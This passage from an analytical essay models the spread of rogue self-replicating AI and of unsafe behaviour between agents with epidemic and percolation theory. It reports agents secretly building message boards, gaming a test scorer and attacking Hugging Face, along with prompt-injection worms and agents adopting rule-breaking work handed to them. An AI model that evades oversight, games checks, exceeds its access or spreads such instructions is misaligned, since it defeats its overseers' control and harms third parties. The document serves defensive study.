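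AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that need fixing. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which its partners use the Mythos model to find flaws in important software. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that by May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly.

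VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws after five months. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so about 4% had a fix. The share was 14% in May, but that figure covered only serious flaws, so the two figures can't be compared to find a trend. VulnCheck also found many discrepancies in the published data. Some fixes may be missing from the count because not every patch gets a public notice, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

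Maintainers face the same problem as a team that can clear only 50 units a day. Large companies have expanded their capacity. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Volunteers who maintain a free program in their spare time can't easily do the same.

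An unfixed flaw helps an uncontrolled AI only if the AI knows about it. While reports of the flaw stay private, the AI would have to find it on its own, which most models that fit on a single graphics card probably can't do yet. The danger grows once the flaw becomes public, because an AI can then use the published description, as the Toronto worm did to attack flaws newer than its model. Releasing a fix can then start a race between owners installing it and the AI attacking the flaw, and the Code Red figures suggest that many owners would be too slow.

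### Removing units worldwide

For an AI that had already spread around the world, governments might consider more drastic measures. Vermeer, in a study for the research organization RAND, examines three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice:

- setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics;
- shutting down the global internet;
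- deploying specialized AI tools against the rogue AI.

The study leaves out more local measures. All three could cause serious collateral damage, and they would affect R in different ways.

If a pulse destroyed 99% of 100,000 units at once and the rest kept doubling every 5.5 days, the population would recover in 37 days. The pulse would also destroy hosts, which would slow the recovery but disable many of the defenders' own machines. As after the Michelangelo scare, a sudden cleanup has a lasting effect only if people use the time to close hosts.

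An internet shutdown would work mainly by stopping replication. With λ at zero and units still lasting eight days on average, 100,000 units would take about 92 days to fall to one. Units that lost their income or their hosted model would stop sooner. But defenders also need the internet to find units and send out patches, so the removal rate μ could fall for the remaining units.

AI tools that find and remove units could raise μ for as long as they kept running. Their capacity could also grow with the outbreak, since defenders can start more copies of a tool faster than they can train people. However, a tool with enough access to remove units could also shut down legitimate systems by mistake.

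Governments might lose time before choosing any of these. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to establish who was behind the attack to shape an international response. If that took a month, the AI in the earlier example would have grown 43-fold.

### Whether an AI is easier to remove than a worm

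An AI needs much more computing power than any of these worms did, which should make it easier to find. Slammer was 376 bytes long, and many people with Code Red probably didn't know that their office computer was running a web server. A unit that runs its own capable model occupies an expensive graphics card, and somebody pays for that card's electricity or rent. If units use stolen accounts, rented servers or hosted models, an account's owner or a provider can cut off many of them at once.

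This advantage will shrink as smaller models become able to replicate. It is also weakest for household devices, whose owners may take years to act, judging by Conficker.

Protecting a host from reinfection is probably harder with an AI than with a worm. Patching one flaw protected a computer from Code Red permanently, but an AI that finds another flaw or a reused password can return to a machine its owner believes is safe. Removal also has to be nearly complete. In the Toronto experiment, one overlooked copy started a second wave because it still had the network's passwords. If defenders clear 95% of units in one sweep but leave those passwords unchanged, an AI that doubles every 5.5 days regains its former size in about 24 days. Changing the passwords before the sweep would slow the survivors, but it might warn an AI watching for signs of discovery.

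## Networks, percolation and spread beyond one organization

The calculations so far mostly assume that any unit can reach any free host. Real computers connect to only some machines, and most of an office computer's connections stay inside the company that owns it. Premise 2 of the threshold argument, that R stays above 1 outside the place where people lost control of the AI, therefore depends on the few connections that lead out.

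### Percolation

Percolation theory describes what happens to a network when each link survives only with probability T. In a large network of computers, if T is small, the surviving links join the computers into small, separate clusters. As T rises, the clusters merge, and above a critical value a giant cluster appears, which contains a fixed share of the network however large the network is. At the critical value, cluster sizes follow a power law, according to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026). Most clusters are small, a few are very large, and there is no typical size.

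Mark Newman applied this to disease in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002). Let T be the chance that an infected computer infects a given neighbor before its own removal. As in the SIR model, removed computers can't be infected again. We can decide in advance, with probability T for each link, whether it would carry the infection. The outbreak then reaches exactly the computers connected to the first infected computer by links that would carry it, so a large outbreak is possible only if these links form a giant cluster.

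A computer's degree is its number of links. For a network wired at random, Newman's threshold is

T = mean degree ÷ (mean squared degree − mean degree)

The squared term appears because an outbreak travels along links. A computer with 300 links is 300 times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as a computer with one, so outbreaks reach well-connected computers early. R is T multiplied by the average number of further links from a computer reached this way, which is (mean squared degree − mean degree) ÷ mean degree.

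Suppose two networks have a mean degree of 10. In the first, links are spread fairly evenly and the mean squared degree is 110. Each computer an outbreak reaches has an average of 10 further links, so the threshold is 0.1. In the second, one computer in a hundred is a hub with 308 links and the others have seven each. The mean squared degree is about 1,000, each computer reached has an average of about 99 further links, and the threshold is about 0.01.

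If T is 0.02, R is 0.2 in the even network and 2 in the uneven one. But a randomly chosen computer has 10 links on average in both networks, so a unit that starts on one sets up 0.2 others on average. Measuring only the first generation therefore wouldn't distinguish an AI that is certain to die out from one that can spread.

Small outbreaks don't show how close a network is to its threshold. At T = 0.009, Newman's formula gives an average outbreak of 1.1 computers in the even network and 1.8 in the uneven one, although the uneven network is only about 10% below its threshold.

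The match with percolation is not exact if some units last much longer than others, because a long-lived unit is more likely to spread along each of its links. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* finds that Newman's results for the threshold, the average outbreak size below it and the final size of an epidemic remain correct, but the probability that an outbreak takes hold changes, as it did in the branching process when lifetimes varied.

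### Scale-free networks

In a scale-free network, the share of computers with k links falls roughly in proportion to 1/k^γ, usually with γ between 2 and 3. Few computers have a very large number of links, but there are enough of them that the mean of k² keeps growing as the network grows. The epidemic threshold therefore falls toward zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found this in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001) for the SIS model, in which cleaned computers can be infected again.

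Researchers wanted to explain why early computer viruses persisted for so long at such low levels. Among 814 viruses reported between 1996 and 2000, many disappeared within two months. The rest lasted on average either about 14 months or six to nine months, depending on their type, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks.

With even mixing, all of these viruses would need an R barely above 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A scale-free network makes it less extreme. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model with an average of six links per computer, the long-run share infected is about 2e^(−1/(3s)), where s is the rate at which an infection crosses one link divided by the removal rate. That share is between 1% and 7% for any s from 0.065 to 0.1, whereas even mixing would require an R between 1.01 and 1.08 for the same shares. The range for s spans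 only about 50%, which is still fairly narrow, so the network explains only part of the coincidence.

The same formula shows that a threshold of zero does not imply wide spread. At s = 0.03, the infection persists on about three computers in 100,000.

*Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) points out that every finite network has a threshold above zero, so the threshold can be exactly zero only in an infinite network. In a finite network it can still be very low. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, calculate that the threshold in one scale-free network of about 10,000 computers is close to a tenth of that in a network with the same average number of links spread evenly.

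The number of links per computer doesn't alone determine the epidemic threshold, however. *Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2008) describes scale-free networks whose threshold stays well above zero at any size. In these networks, paths between computers are long, and hubs tend to connect to poorly connected computers rather than to one another.

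### Hubs that owners clean but do not close

Newman's formula fails when an infection can return along the link it came by. The usual threshold for the SIS model comes from a table with a row and a column for each computer, containing a 1 where two computers are linked and a 0 elsewhere. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the network amplifies an infection, as it did for the two types of host earlier. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the standard rule that an infection dies out exponentially if s is below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue and can persist if s is above it. In the exact model, an infection always dies out exponentially when s is below this value, but it may also die out when s is slightly above it.

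Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, show that a hub and its neighbors can sustain an infection by themselves once s exceeds 1 divided by the square root of the hub's number of links. For a hub with 10,000 links, the threshold is 0.01.

Suppose s is 0.02. The hub infects about 200 neighbors before its owner cleans it. Each neighbor then has about a 2% chance of reinfecting the hub before being cleaned itself, so the neighbors cause about four reinfections on average. The infection persists even if the neighbors have no other links.

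If the owner also closes the way in, the hub can infect its neighbors only once, and this loop ends. In Castellano and Pastor-Satorras's simulations of the SIR model, the threshold stayed near 0.31 for every network size tested, while the eigenvalue rule predicted values between 0.06 and 0.11. Changing a stolen password after a cleanup therefore matters most on machines with many connections.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras consider the SIS result of limited interest for human diseases, because people's contacts change quickly. It may matter more for computers, because a server that manages a company's other machines can keep the same connections for years.

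### Protecting hubs

In the uneven network with 308-link hubs, about 31% of link ends belong to hubs. Closing the hubs, which are 1% of the computers, raises the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.24. Defenders who chose computers at random would have to close about 96% of them for the same effect, because few of the computers they picked would be hubs.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, used SIS simulations with s = 0.25 to compare protecting computers at random with protecting the best-connected ones first. In an even network, either strategy ended the infection once about 38% of computers were protected. In a scale-free network with the same average number of links, protecting the best-connected 16% was enough, but random protection had to cover almost every computer. They also simulated an infection on a 6,313-node map of part of the internet. Randomly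 protecting a quarter of the nodes reduced the infected share by less than half, while protecting the hubs ended the infection with only a very small share of nodes protected.

Defenders often have no complete map of their network. For such cases, *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* proposes picking a random computer and protecting one of its neighbors instead. In the uneven example, this picks a hub 31% of the time, compared with 1% when picking computers at random.

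Hubs seem to matter among AI agents too. In the experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the three agents that infected the most others were each the most widely read agent in their run. The paper suggests that screening what such agents write could prevent a disproportionate share of the spread.

### From one firm to the next

Links between computers also cluster inside organizations. Epidemiologists have long studied the same pattern in households, where people infect their families far more easily than strangers. *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing* (Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba, 1997) treats each local outbreak as a single individual in a larger branching process. Wide spread then depends on how many new groups each affected group infects.

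The between-organization reproduction number, R*, is the average number of other organizations to which an uncontrolled AI spreads from one affected organization. It equals the average number of machines affected in one organization multiplied by the average number of other organizations to which the AI spreads from each of those machines.

Suppose an outbreak affects 200 machines in a firm and each has a 0.2% chance of seeding another firm. R* is then 200 × 0.002 = 0.4. Spread between firms is certain to end, even though R may be well above 1 inside each firm. On average, the outbreak reaches 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 firms, including the first.

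If the chance per machine is 0.6%, R* is 1.2 and the AI can keep spreading from firm to firm. It may still die out by chance, with probability 0.69 if the number of firms that each firm seeds follows a Poisson distribution. If it doesn't die out, it eventually reaches about 31% of firms, assuming that firms mix evenly and can't be invaded again once they have cleared the AI. Within a firm, the two cases need to differ only in how often a unit gets out.

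The opposite error is also possible. Suppose each unit sets up an average of 0.8 others inside its own firm and 0.25 in other firms. A test on a closed network would give an R of 0.8, which implies extinction. But an outbreak inside one firm averages five units, as in the earlier calculation, and those five start outbreaks in an average of 1.25 other firms. The AI can therefore spread even though it would die out inside any one firm. The threshold argument holds only if R includes the units set up in other firms, which brings it to 1.05.

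An AI that affects many machines in one organization can spread to others even if each machine is very unlikely to seed another firm. If 200 machines are affected, R* reaches 1 when each has a 0.5% chance of doing so. If 20,000 are affected, the chance need only be 0.005%. Ball and colleagues call this effect amplification and conclude that vaccination should concentrate on making local outbreaks smaller. For a company, that would mean limiting how many of its own machines one intruder can reach.

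### The global invasion threshold

Physicists reached a similar result for cities connected by travel. Colizza and Vespignani (2008), in *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks*, show that a disease needs R above 1 to cause an outbreak in a city, and also needs R* above 1 to reach a substantial share of cities. They call the second condition the global invasion threshold. When R is only slightly above 1, their formula is approximately

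R* = infected travelers per city × (R − 1) × unevenness of the network

The factor R − 1 approximates 1 − 1/R, the chance that one infected traveler starts a lasting outbreak. Likewise, if R is 1.25 for an AI inside the next firm, only 20% of arriving units start a lasting population. To have the example's 0.2% chance of seeding that firm, each machine would then need a 1% chance of placing a unit there.

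R* is therefore very sensitive to R when R is just above 1. If slower replication reduces R from 1.25 to 1.125 in every firm, the share of machines an outbreak reaches falls from 37% to 21%, and the chance that an arrival takes hold falls from 20% to 11%. Together these changes cut R* to about a third of its original value, so an R* of 1.2 becomes about 0.4 even if the links between firms stay the same.

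Uneven networks are harder to defend. In Colizza and Vespignani's formula, R* is multiplied by a measure of unevenness, (mean squared degree − mean degree) ÷ (mean degree)². For the two networks with a mean degree of 10, this factor is 1 in the even network and 9.9 in the uneven one. If the nodes are firms instead of computers, an R* of 0.4 in the even network becomes about 4 in the uneven one, even though the average firm and the 0.2% chance per machine are the same. The calculation assumes that firms with more links also have proportionally more machines.

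Colizza and Vespignani also estimate that, with realistic travel and population figures, cutting human travel to a tenth would not stop a global epidemic. That estimate is of little use for predicting how an AI would spread, because nobody knows how far above 1 its R* would be. If R* were 1.2, cutting the chance of seeding by a fifth would be enough to stop the spread.

### Bounded persistence and the time a firm stays affected

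In terms of these two thresholds, bounded persistence means that R is above 1 inside a firm but R* is below 1. The AI can sustain itself in a firm it has reached, but it can't keep spreading from firm to firm.

R* also depends on how long each firm takes to clear the AI. Suppose 200 units are running in a firm at any time, and each has a 0.01% chance per day of seeding another firm. The firm then seeds one other every 50 days on average. If firms clear the AI in 20 days, R* is 0.4, but if they take 60 days, it is 1.2. A firm that never clears the AI will eventually seed others, however small the daily chance.

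Animal diseases provide real examples, because veterinarians calculate one R for spread between animals and another for spread between farms. *Estimation of the herd-level basic reproduction number for African swine fever* used data from Vietnam in 2019. The R between farms is 2.48 if an affected farm stays infectious for 15 days and 4.95 if it stays infectious for 30 days. At that rate of spread, R would have fallen below 1 only if farms had stopped being infectious within about six days.

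*Evaluating Surveillance Strategies for the Early Detection of Low Pathogenicity Avian Influenza* judges surveillance by a similar measure, the average number of other farms an infected farm affects before the outbreak is detected. If the average is below 1, detection comes early enough to prevent an epidemic. A company could judge its monitoring the same way, since finding every unit matters less to other companies than detecting the outbreak before it spreads to them.

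R is usually lower between farms than within them, according to *The Reproduction Number of Swine Viral Respiratory Diseases*, probably because animals on the same farm have more contact. R between farms can also differ greatly by type of farm. *The optimisation of Salmonella surveillance programmes for pullet and layer farms* models one type of Salmonella in Israel and estimates that, without surveillance, R is 0.52 for farms that raise young hens but at least 1 for about 74% of egg farms. An average R* over all companies could similarly hide a few types of company that do most of the seeding.

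Even with R* below 1, an AI can persist if new escapes keep happening. For example, if one escape a month starts an outbreak in a new firm, R* is 0.4, and each firm takes 20 days to clear it, then about 1.1 firms are affected at any time on average.

No experiment has measured R* for an AI. The Toronto worm ran on an isolated network, so it could not spread any further. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can cross from one organization to another with stolen credentials. But a break-in seeds a second organization only if it leaves a unit running there, and one crossing is not enough to estimate an average. Premise 2 therefore has the least direct evidence of any part of the threshold argument.

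### The links an AI could use

A stolen credential is the closest equivalent of a link in a percolation model. If a contractor's account works at two firms, a unit that finds the password at one firm can try it at the other. Defenders can remove the link by changing the password.

Software suppliers are hubs, but most of their links run one way, from supplier to customer. Suppose a supplier with 5,000 customers sends out an update that contains an AI, and a unit starts at 10% of them, or 500 firms. If those firms have no access to the supplier or to one another, they seed nobody and the spread stops after one generation. One supplier can seed this many firms even when the average R* is below 1. The spread could continue if some of the customers were suppliers themselves.

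Two firms that use the same cloud provider aren't necessarily linked, because providers keep their customers' systems apart. They would become linked if a unit got into the provider's own management systems.

Common software makes the firms that use it available as hosts, though it doesn't create a path between them by itself. If the software is open to the internet, a unit in one firm can attack any other firm that uses it, even if the two have never done business. The network then hardly restricts the AI, whose spread depends mostly on the pool of available hosts. However, a single patch can close all of these firms to the AI if they install it.

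Some of the best data on links come from AI agents working on shared code. Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, studied 33,105 code changes that AI agents had submitted to 2,731 public projects. Two changes counted as linked if they were open at the same time and modified the same file, since a mistake in one could then spread to the other. The average change had about 2.6 links, but a change at the end of a randomly chosen link had, on average, about 108 other links. Under Newman's formula, mistakes would keep spreading through a random network with these link counts if they crossed more than about one link in a hundred.

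Russo's network concerns mistakes in code, not running units, and he did not measure how often a mistake crosses a link. The links also built up over seven months, and no project had more than 139 changes open at once. But the data show that agents' ordinary work can produce a very uneven network, in which the average number of links predicts spread poorly.

### An AI that chooses its targets

Newman's formula assumes that T is the same for every link, or varies independently of where the link leads. An AI that picks its targets breaks this assumption. It might concentrate on hubs because they lead to more machines, or avoid them because they are better protected. Russo notes that the formula underestimates R if crossing is more likely at well-connected nodes, and overestimates R if crossing is less likely there.

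The size of the error can be calculated for the network with 308-link hubs. In each row, an infection crosses 0.8% of links on average:

| Chance of crossing a link to a hub | Chance of crossing a link to an ordinary computer | R |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.27% | 1.9 |
| 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.79 |
| 0.2% | 1.07% | 0.23 |

An AI with the same average T can therefore spread or quickly die out, depending on whether hubs are easier or harder to enter than other machines.

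Percolation also assumes that every link gets its own chance to carry the infection, but a unit on a hub may not last long enough to try them all. The Toronto worm's units each made about 0.6 attempts a day, so a unit that lasted eight days would try about five targets, whether it had 10 links or was on a hub with 308. For an AI this slow, hubs lower the threshold much less than Newman's formula implies. They regain their importance if one success at the hub reaches many machines at once, as with a supplier's update, or if the hub can run many units in parallel.

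The network can also change while the AI spreads. For example, a unit that finds a new password adds a link. Newman's model gives each link only one chance to transmit, but the worm's copies tried the same machines repeatedly. Wu and colleagues note that a shared resource can connect agents that otherwise work separately. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' message board was a repurposed store of software packages, and Russo observes that no project's version history would have recorded the change.

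Defenders may miss many of the links through which an AI could spread, as veterinarians do with livestock disease. *Unveiling invisible farm‐to‐farm PRRSV‐2 transmission links and routes* reconstructed how a pig virus had moved between farms and found that more than 80% of transmissions matched no recorded movement of animals. A company that estimated R* only from its list of suppliers and shared accounts could easily underestimate it.

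## Unsafe behavior passed between agents already running

The threshold at R = 1 also applies when an unsafe strategy spreads between agents that are already running and no new system starts. R is then the average number of other agents that one affected agent converts before it stops:

R = contacts per day × chance of adoption × days until correction

A contact occurs when a clean agent reads something that an affected agent wrote. Adoption has to include passing the strategy on, because an agent that only follows it doesn't spread it. Correction happens when the agent or its operator stops the behavior, or when the agent's task ends. If an affected agent reaches four clean agents a day, one in ten of them adopts the strategy, and correction takes five days, R is 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.

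Researchers first demonstrated this kind of spread in 2024. Morris II spread between email assistants, and Prompt Infection spread between agents in direct conversation. According to *AgentWorm*, Morris II stopped once assistants no longer retrieved the infected message, so forgetting acted as a correction. Agent Smith spread through simulated agents that chatted in random pairs. Only the agent asking the questions could infect its partner, and each agent asked the questions in half of its chats. The infection therefore persisted only if an infected questioner's chance of passing it on in a chat was more than twice an infected agent's chance of recovering in a round.

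### How readily agents adopt unsafe work

Wu and colleagues at Tencent measured adoption with 20 test scenarios called RogueHandoff-20. Each scenario gave an agent a task that it could finish either safely or by breaking a rule. Some agents received the ordinary task, and others received a direct request to break the rule. A third group took over from another agent that had already begun breaking the rule, and received no new instruction except to continue. The researchers counted harm only if the agent itself then carried out the forbidden action.

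| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after taking over unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

The two GLM models refused most direct requests to misbehave, but in about half of the scenarios they went along with the same behavior when it looked like work in progress. Testing a model only with direct requests can therefore badly underestimate how easily it would pick up the behavior from another agent.

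The low harm on normal tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because twenty clean runs are compatible with a true harm rate as high as 14%. Even a tiny rate would soon produce a first case in a large group of agents. If one decision in a million goes wrong and the agents make a million decisions a day, at least one goes wrong on 63% of days. How far the unsafe behavior then spreads depends on R.

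At a 40% adoption rate, R exceeds 1 if an affected agent's work reaches more than 2.5 clean agents before correction, and this threshold falls to 1.05 as the adoption rate rises to 95%. These thresholds assume that every agent that adopts the behavior also passes it on, which this experiment did not test. The researchers supplied the unsafe work and stopped after one handover, so they measured only one factor of R, the adoption rate, and did not observe an outbreak.

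They also passed three test markers between two supposedly separate environments in one widely used evaluation tool. The same kind of transfer failed in another tool, which gives each run its own network. An operator who counts only the messages that agents are supposed to exchange could wrongly conclude that there are no contacts.

### Agents rarely correct themselves

An agent could keep an unsafe instruction for a very long time if nobody intervenes. In *AgentWorm*, researchers left an unsafe instruction with OpenClaw agents and restarted each agent five times. The instruction survived in all 90 trials. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports no measurable loss of the unsafe instruction among 1,473 infected assistants over 15 time steps.

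An absence of harm can also be mistaken for correction. When Wu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash only part of the other agent's unsafe work, it did no harm in any of the 60 runs, but it never completed the task safely either. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved.

Removing the original source of unsafe behavior may not stop its spread. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that save the tools they write and use saved tools as models for new ones. After the researchers planted a few unsafe tools, the agents wrote more, until the collections held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many unsafe tools as at the start. With three of the six models, the infection continued after the researchers removed every planted tool. An agent in this experiment mostly infects its own later work, so resetting its current task would do little while the saved tools remain.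 A fixed warning in the agents' instructions cut the share of tasks that added an unsafe tool to 6.7% or less, so reducing adoption was easier than clearing the infection.

### The projected R of 21 to 32

*AgentWorm* reports the highest estimate of R. It tested five AI models in 2,250 trials. Depending on the model, the infection took hold, did its harm and passed itself on in 40% to 84% of trials. The paper then put these rates into an SIS model of 40,000 agents. Each round, every infected agent meets five others and operators clean 5% of infected agents. This gives an R between 21 and 32, and the infection settles at 95% to 97% of all agents.

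That R depends heavily on the assumed cleanup rate of 5% per round. At that rate, an agent stays infected for 20 rounds on average and has 100 contacts in that time. If operators clean half of the infected agents each round, R falls to between 1.6 and 2.4, and the infection settles at 37% to 58% of agents.

The model also assumes even mixing, so each of those 100 contacts can be with a different agent. Real agents probably interact with the same agents repeatedly. If every agent has five fixed contacts, one of them is usually the agent that infected it, which leaves four to infect. R for first infections then can't exceed about 4, however long the agent stays infected.

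The assumption of a constant success rate is also doubtful. The published rates allow up to three attempts per target, and the AI models gave in on the first attempt only 22% to 62% of the time. The epidemic model applies the same chance of success to every later meeting, although an agent that has refused three times may well keep refusing. If each of the four remaining contacts either gives in within the first three attempts or never does, R is between 1.6 and 3.4.

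One error, however, makes the success rate understate how often the infection spreads. A trial counted as a success only if the infected agent also carried out the harmful action, but an agent can pass an instruction on without acting on it. Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, passed the infection on in 55% of trials but met all the conditions for success in only 40%.

R probably stays above 1 after these changes, at least for agents with default settings and inattentive operators, but defenders need to protect fewer agents. By the earlier rule that they must protect more than 1 − 1/R of the hosts, an R of 21 to 32 requires protecting at least 95% of agents, while an R of 1.6 to 3.4 requires 38% to 70%. OpenClaw already has a setting that isolates an agent's tools from the machine it runs on, and this setting stopped the spread in every test. None of the 82 public configuration files the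 researchers could read had it switched on.

### R and dispersion measured from lineages

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a rarer kind of R, one counted from records of which agent infected which. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not message one another, so an unsafe instruction could spread only through the documents that people asked their assistants to read and write. The largest tests started with 30 assistants and three infected documents, and the researchers ran them three times with each of four models.

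| Model | Share of assistants infected | R for those infected by step 15 | R for those infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 | above 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

R fell below 1 as the assistants ran short of uninfected readers. Some fall was unavoidable, since every infected assistant except the first few caught the infection from exactly one other. Over a whole outbreak in a closed group, each infected assistant therefore infects just under one other on average, and if early cases infect more than that, later ones must infect fewer. The most widely read assistants also tended to be infected early, which left less-read ones to spread the infection later.

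The early R values are based on only 19 to 30 infections per model. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early R would be about 1.4 instead of 2.12. Across all models, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. Luna was the exception, as none of its assistants infected more than three others.

This unevenness should have made some outbreaks fail. With the pooled values, an R of 1.66 and a k of 0.79, the earlier formula gives an extinction probability of 0.64 from one founder and 0.26 from three. Yet all twelve runs produced large outbreaks, which would happen only about one time in 40. The pooled k may be too low for the early stage because it includes data from assistants infected late, when few clean readers remained.

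Documents also gave the infection more chances to spread than a branching process allows. In one run, an assistant read its infected document and ignored it, but three others later read the same document and adopted the instruction. In another run, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the run's 30 infections. Resetting every infected assistant would not have ended that outbreak, because the document would have remained. The time until correction in the formula for R should therefore run until the last infected message disappears, even if the agent that wrote it recovered much earlier.

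Limited contact with infected documents held back the spread more than resistance to their instructions did. In smaller groups of 3 to 12 assistants, a clean assistant that read an infected document adopted the instruction 69% of the time with Luna and every time with DeepSeek. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, depending on the model. Most of the instructions were harmless preferences or false beliefs, and resistance still mattered when they were plainly harmful. When every instruction undermined security, the share of assistants infected fell from 38% to 27% with Luna, though only from 98% to 91% with DeepSeek.

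### Contagion that needs several exposures

These calculations assume simple contagion, in which one exposure can be enough and each further exposure adds an independent chance of transmission. But people may join a protest or adopt a costly new technology only after several acquaintances have done so, which sociologists call complex contagion.

The difference changes what a defender can learn from R. Suppose each of 1,000 agents reads five messages a round from randomly chosen others, adopts a strategy only if at least two of the five recommend it, and has a 10% chance of correction per round once affected. A single affected agent converts nobody, so a test that starts with one agent gives an R of zero. With five affected agents, about twice as many are corrected as converted each round. The two rates balance at about ten affected agents, and with twenty, nearly twice as many are converted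 as corrected. The strategy therefore dies out if it starts with a few agents and spreads if it starts with more, even though the agents are equally easy to persuade in both cases.

Complex contagion also does not spread easily between organizations. One shared account may carry a simple contagion into a new firm, but complex contagion needs several sources, and agents there would encounter the strategy from only one. It spreads much more easily in closely connected groups, where several affected agents can reach the same agent.

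The laboratory evidence so far points to simple contagion. In the 30-assistant tests, 286 assistants became infected without starting with an infected document, and 256 of them adopted the instruction the first time they read one. Complex contagion also predicts that an agent becomes more likely to give in after earlier exposures, but in *AgentWorm* the chance fell after the first attempt for all five models. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in 54% of the time on the first attempt, and the later attempts imply only about 31% each among the cases where it had refused. If the easier cases gave in first, that would lower the later rates and could hide some reinforcement, but there is no sign of a large effect.

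Both experiments used instructions that researchers had designed to spread. The repeated attempts in *AgentWorm* also came from one agent, while complex contagion usually depends on hearing from several. Agents might need more confirmation before joining something risky that another agent came up with on its own, and the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence that they do.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

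According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May, two months before the attack, in an internal store of software packages that they could all use. On June 27 a security alert led staff to agents using the store as a message board during a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After agents gained administrator control of the store, OpenAI took it offline on July 5, made some repairs and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day agents had found another way to leave messages.

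METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher, describes what happened next on the new board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 were using the board, and by July 13 about 1,200 had taken part. At first the agents mostly worked together on valid solutions to their tasks, but by July 10 most messages were about ways to trick the test's automatic scorer.

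Early on July 11, one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. After a second agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack, and about 700 eventually took part. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand and found that over 90% of them joined quickly.

That sequence would fit complex contagion, in which agents wait for a second source before committing. It would also fit simple contagion if the second post was clearer or easier to use.

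Message boards also don't fit the usual assumptions about contacts, because one post can reach hundreds of readers. A few agents can therefore account for most of the spread while the rest convert no other agents. While active, one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

METR found that the agents recognized the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help other agents. Activity dropped on July 12 when many runs ended, not because the agents reconsidered. Those runs included the ones of all the central coordinators METR identified, and METR could not determine why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in only on July 20, when it disabled 311 repositories that had served as message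 boards.

### Contagion, common inputs or independent discovery

The agents met on one board, but Wu and colleagues caution that this does not show how they found it. It helps to treat finding the board and joining the attack as separate events, because the evidence about them differs.

Common inputs probably explain much of why agents looked for workarounds. Some of the test's tasks were impossible, which pushed agents to try other routes. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. About 95% of the agents involved also ran on the same internal research model, whose training overlapped with the earlier board and had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings.

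The board's return in July supports the same explanation. New agents started again within about a day of the tests resuming, even though taking the store offline should have ended the habit if only the messages sustained it. A subcritical infection similarly keeps reappearing while its source remains. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence that conditions common to all the agents affected how often unsafe behavior started, but it doesn't show how far that behavior would spread afterwards.

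Independent discovery also played some part. Agents had set up a different board, using another method, about five hours before the main one. The package store did not hide users' activity from each other, so an agent could come across the others without anyone directing it to them.

Contagion better explains the attack itself. Hundreds of agents already working on other projects joined in soon after particular posts appeared, using passwords and methods that individual agents had found and shared. Common training or separate discovery is unlikely to explain why so many turned toward the same company within hours. Still, many of them may have reacted to the same few posts, which would make the spread closer to a broadcast than to a long chain of agents converting one another.

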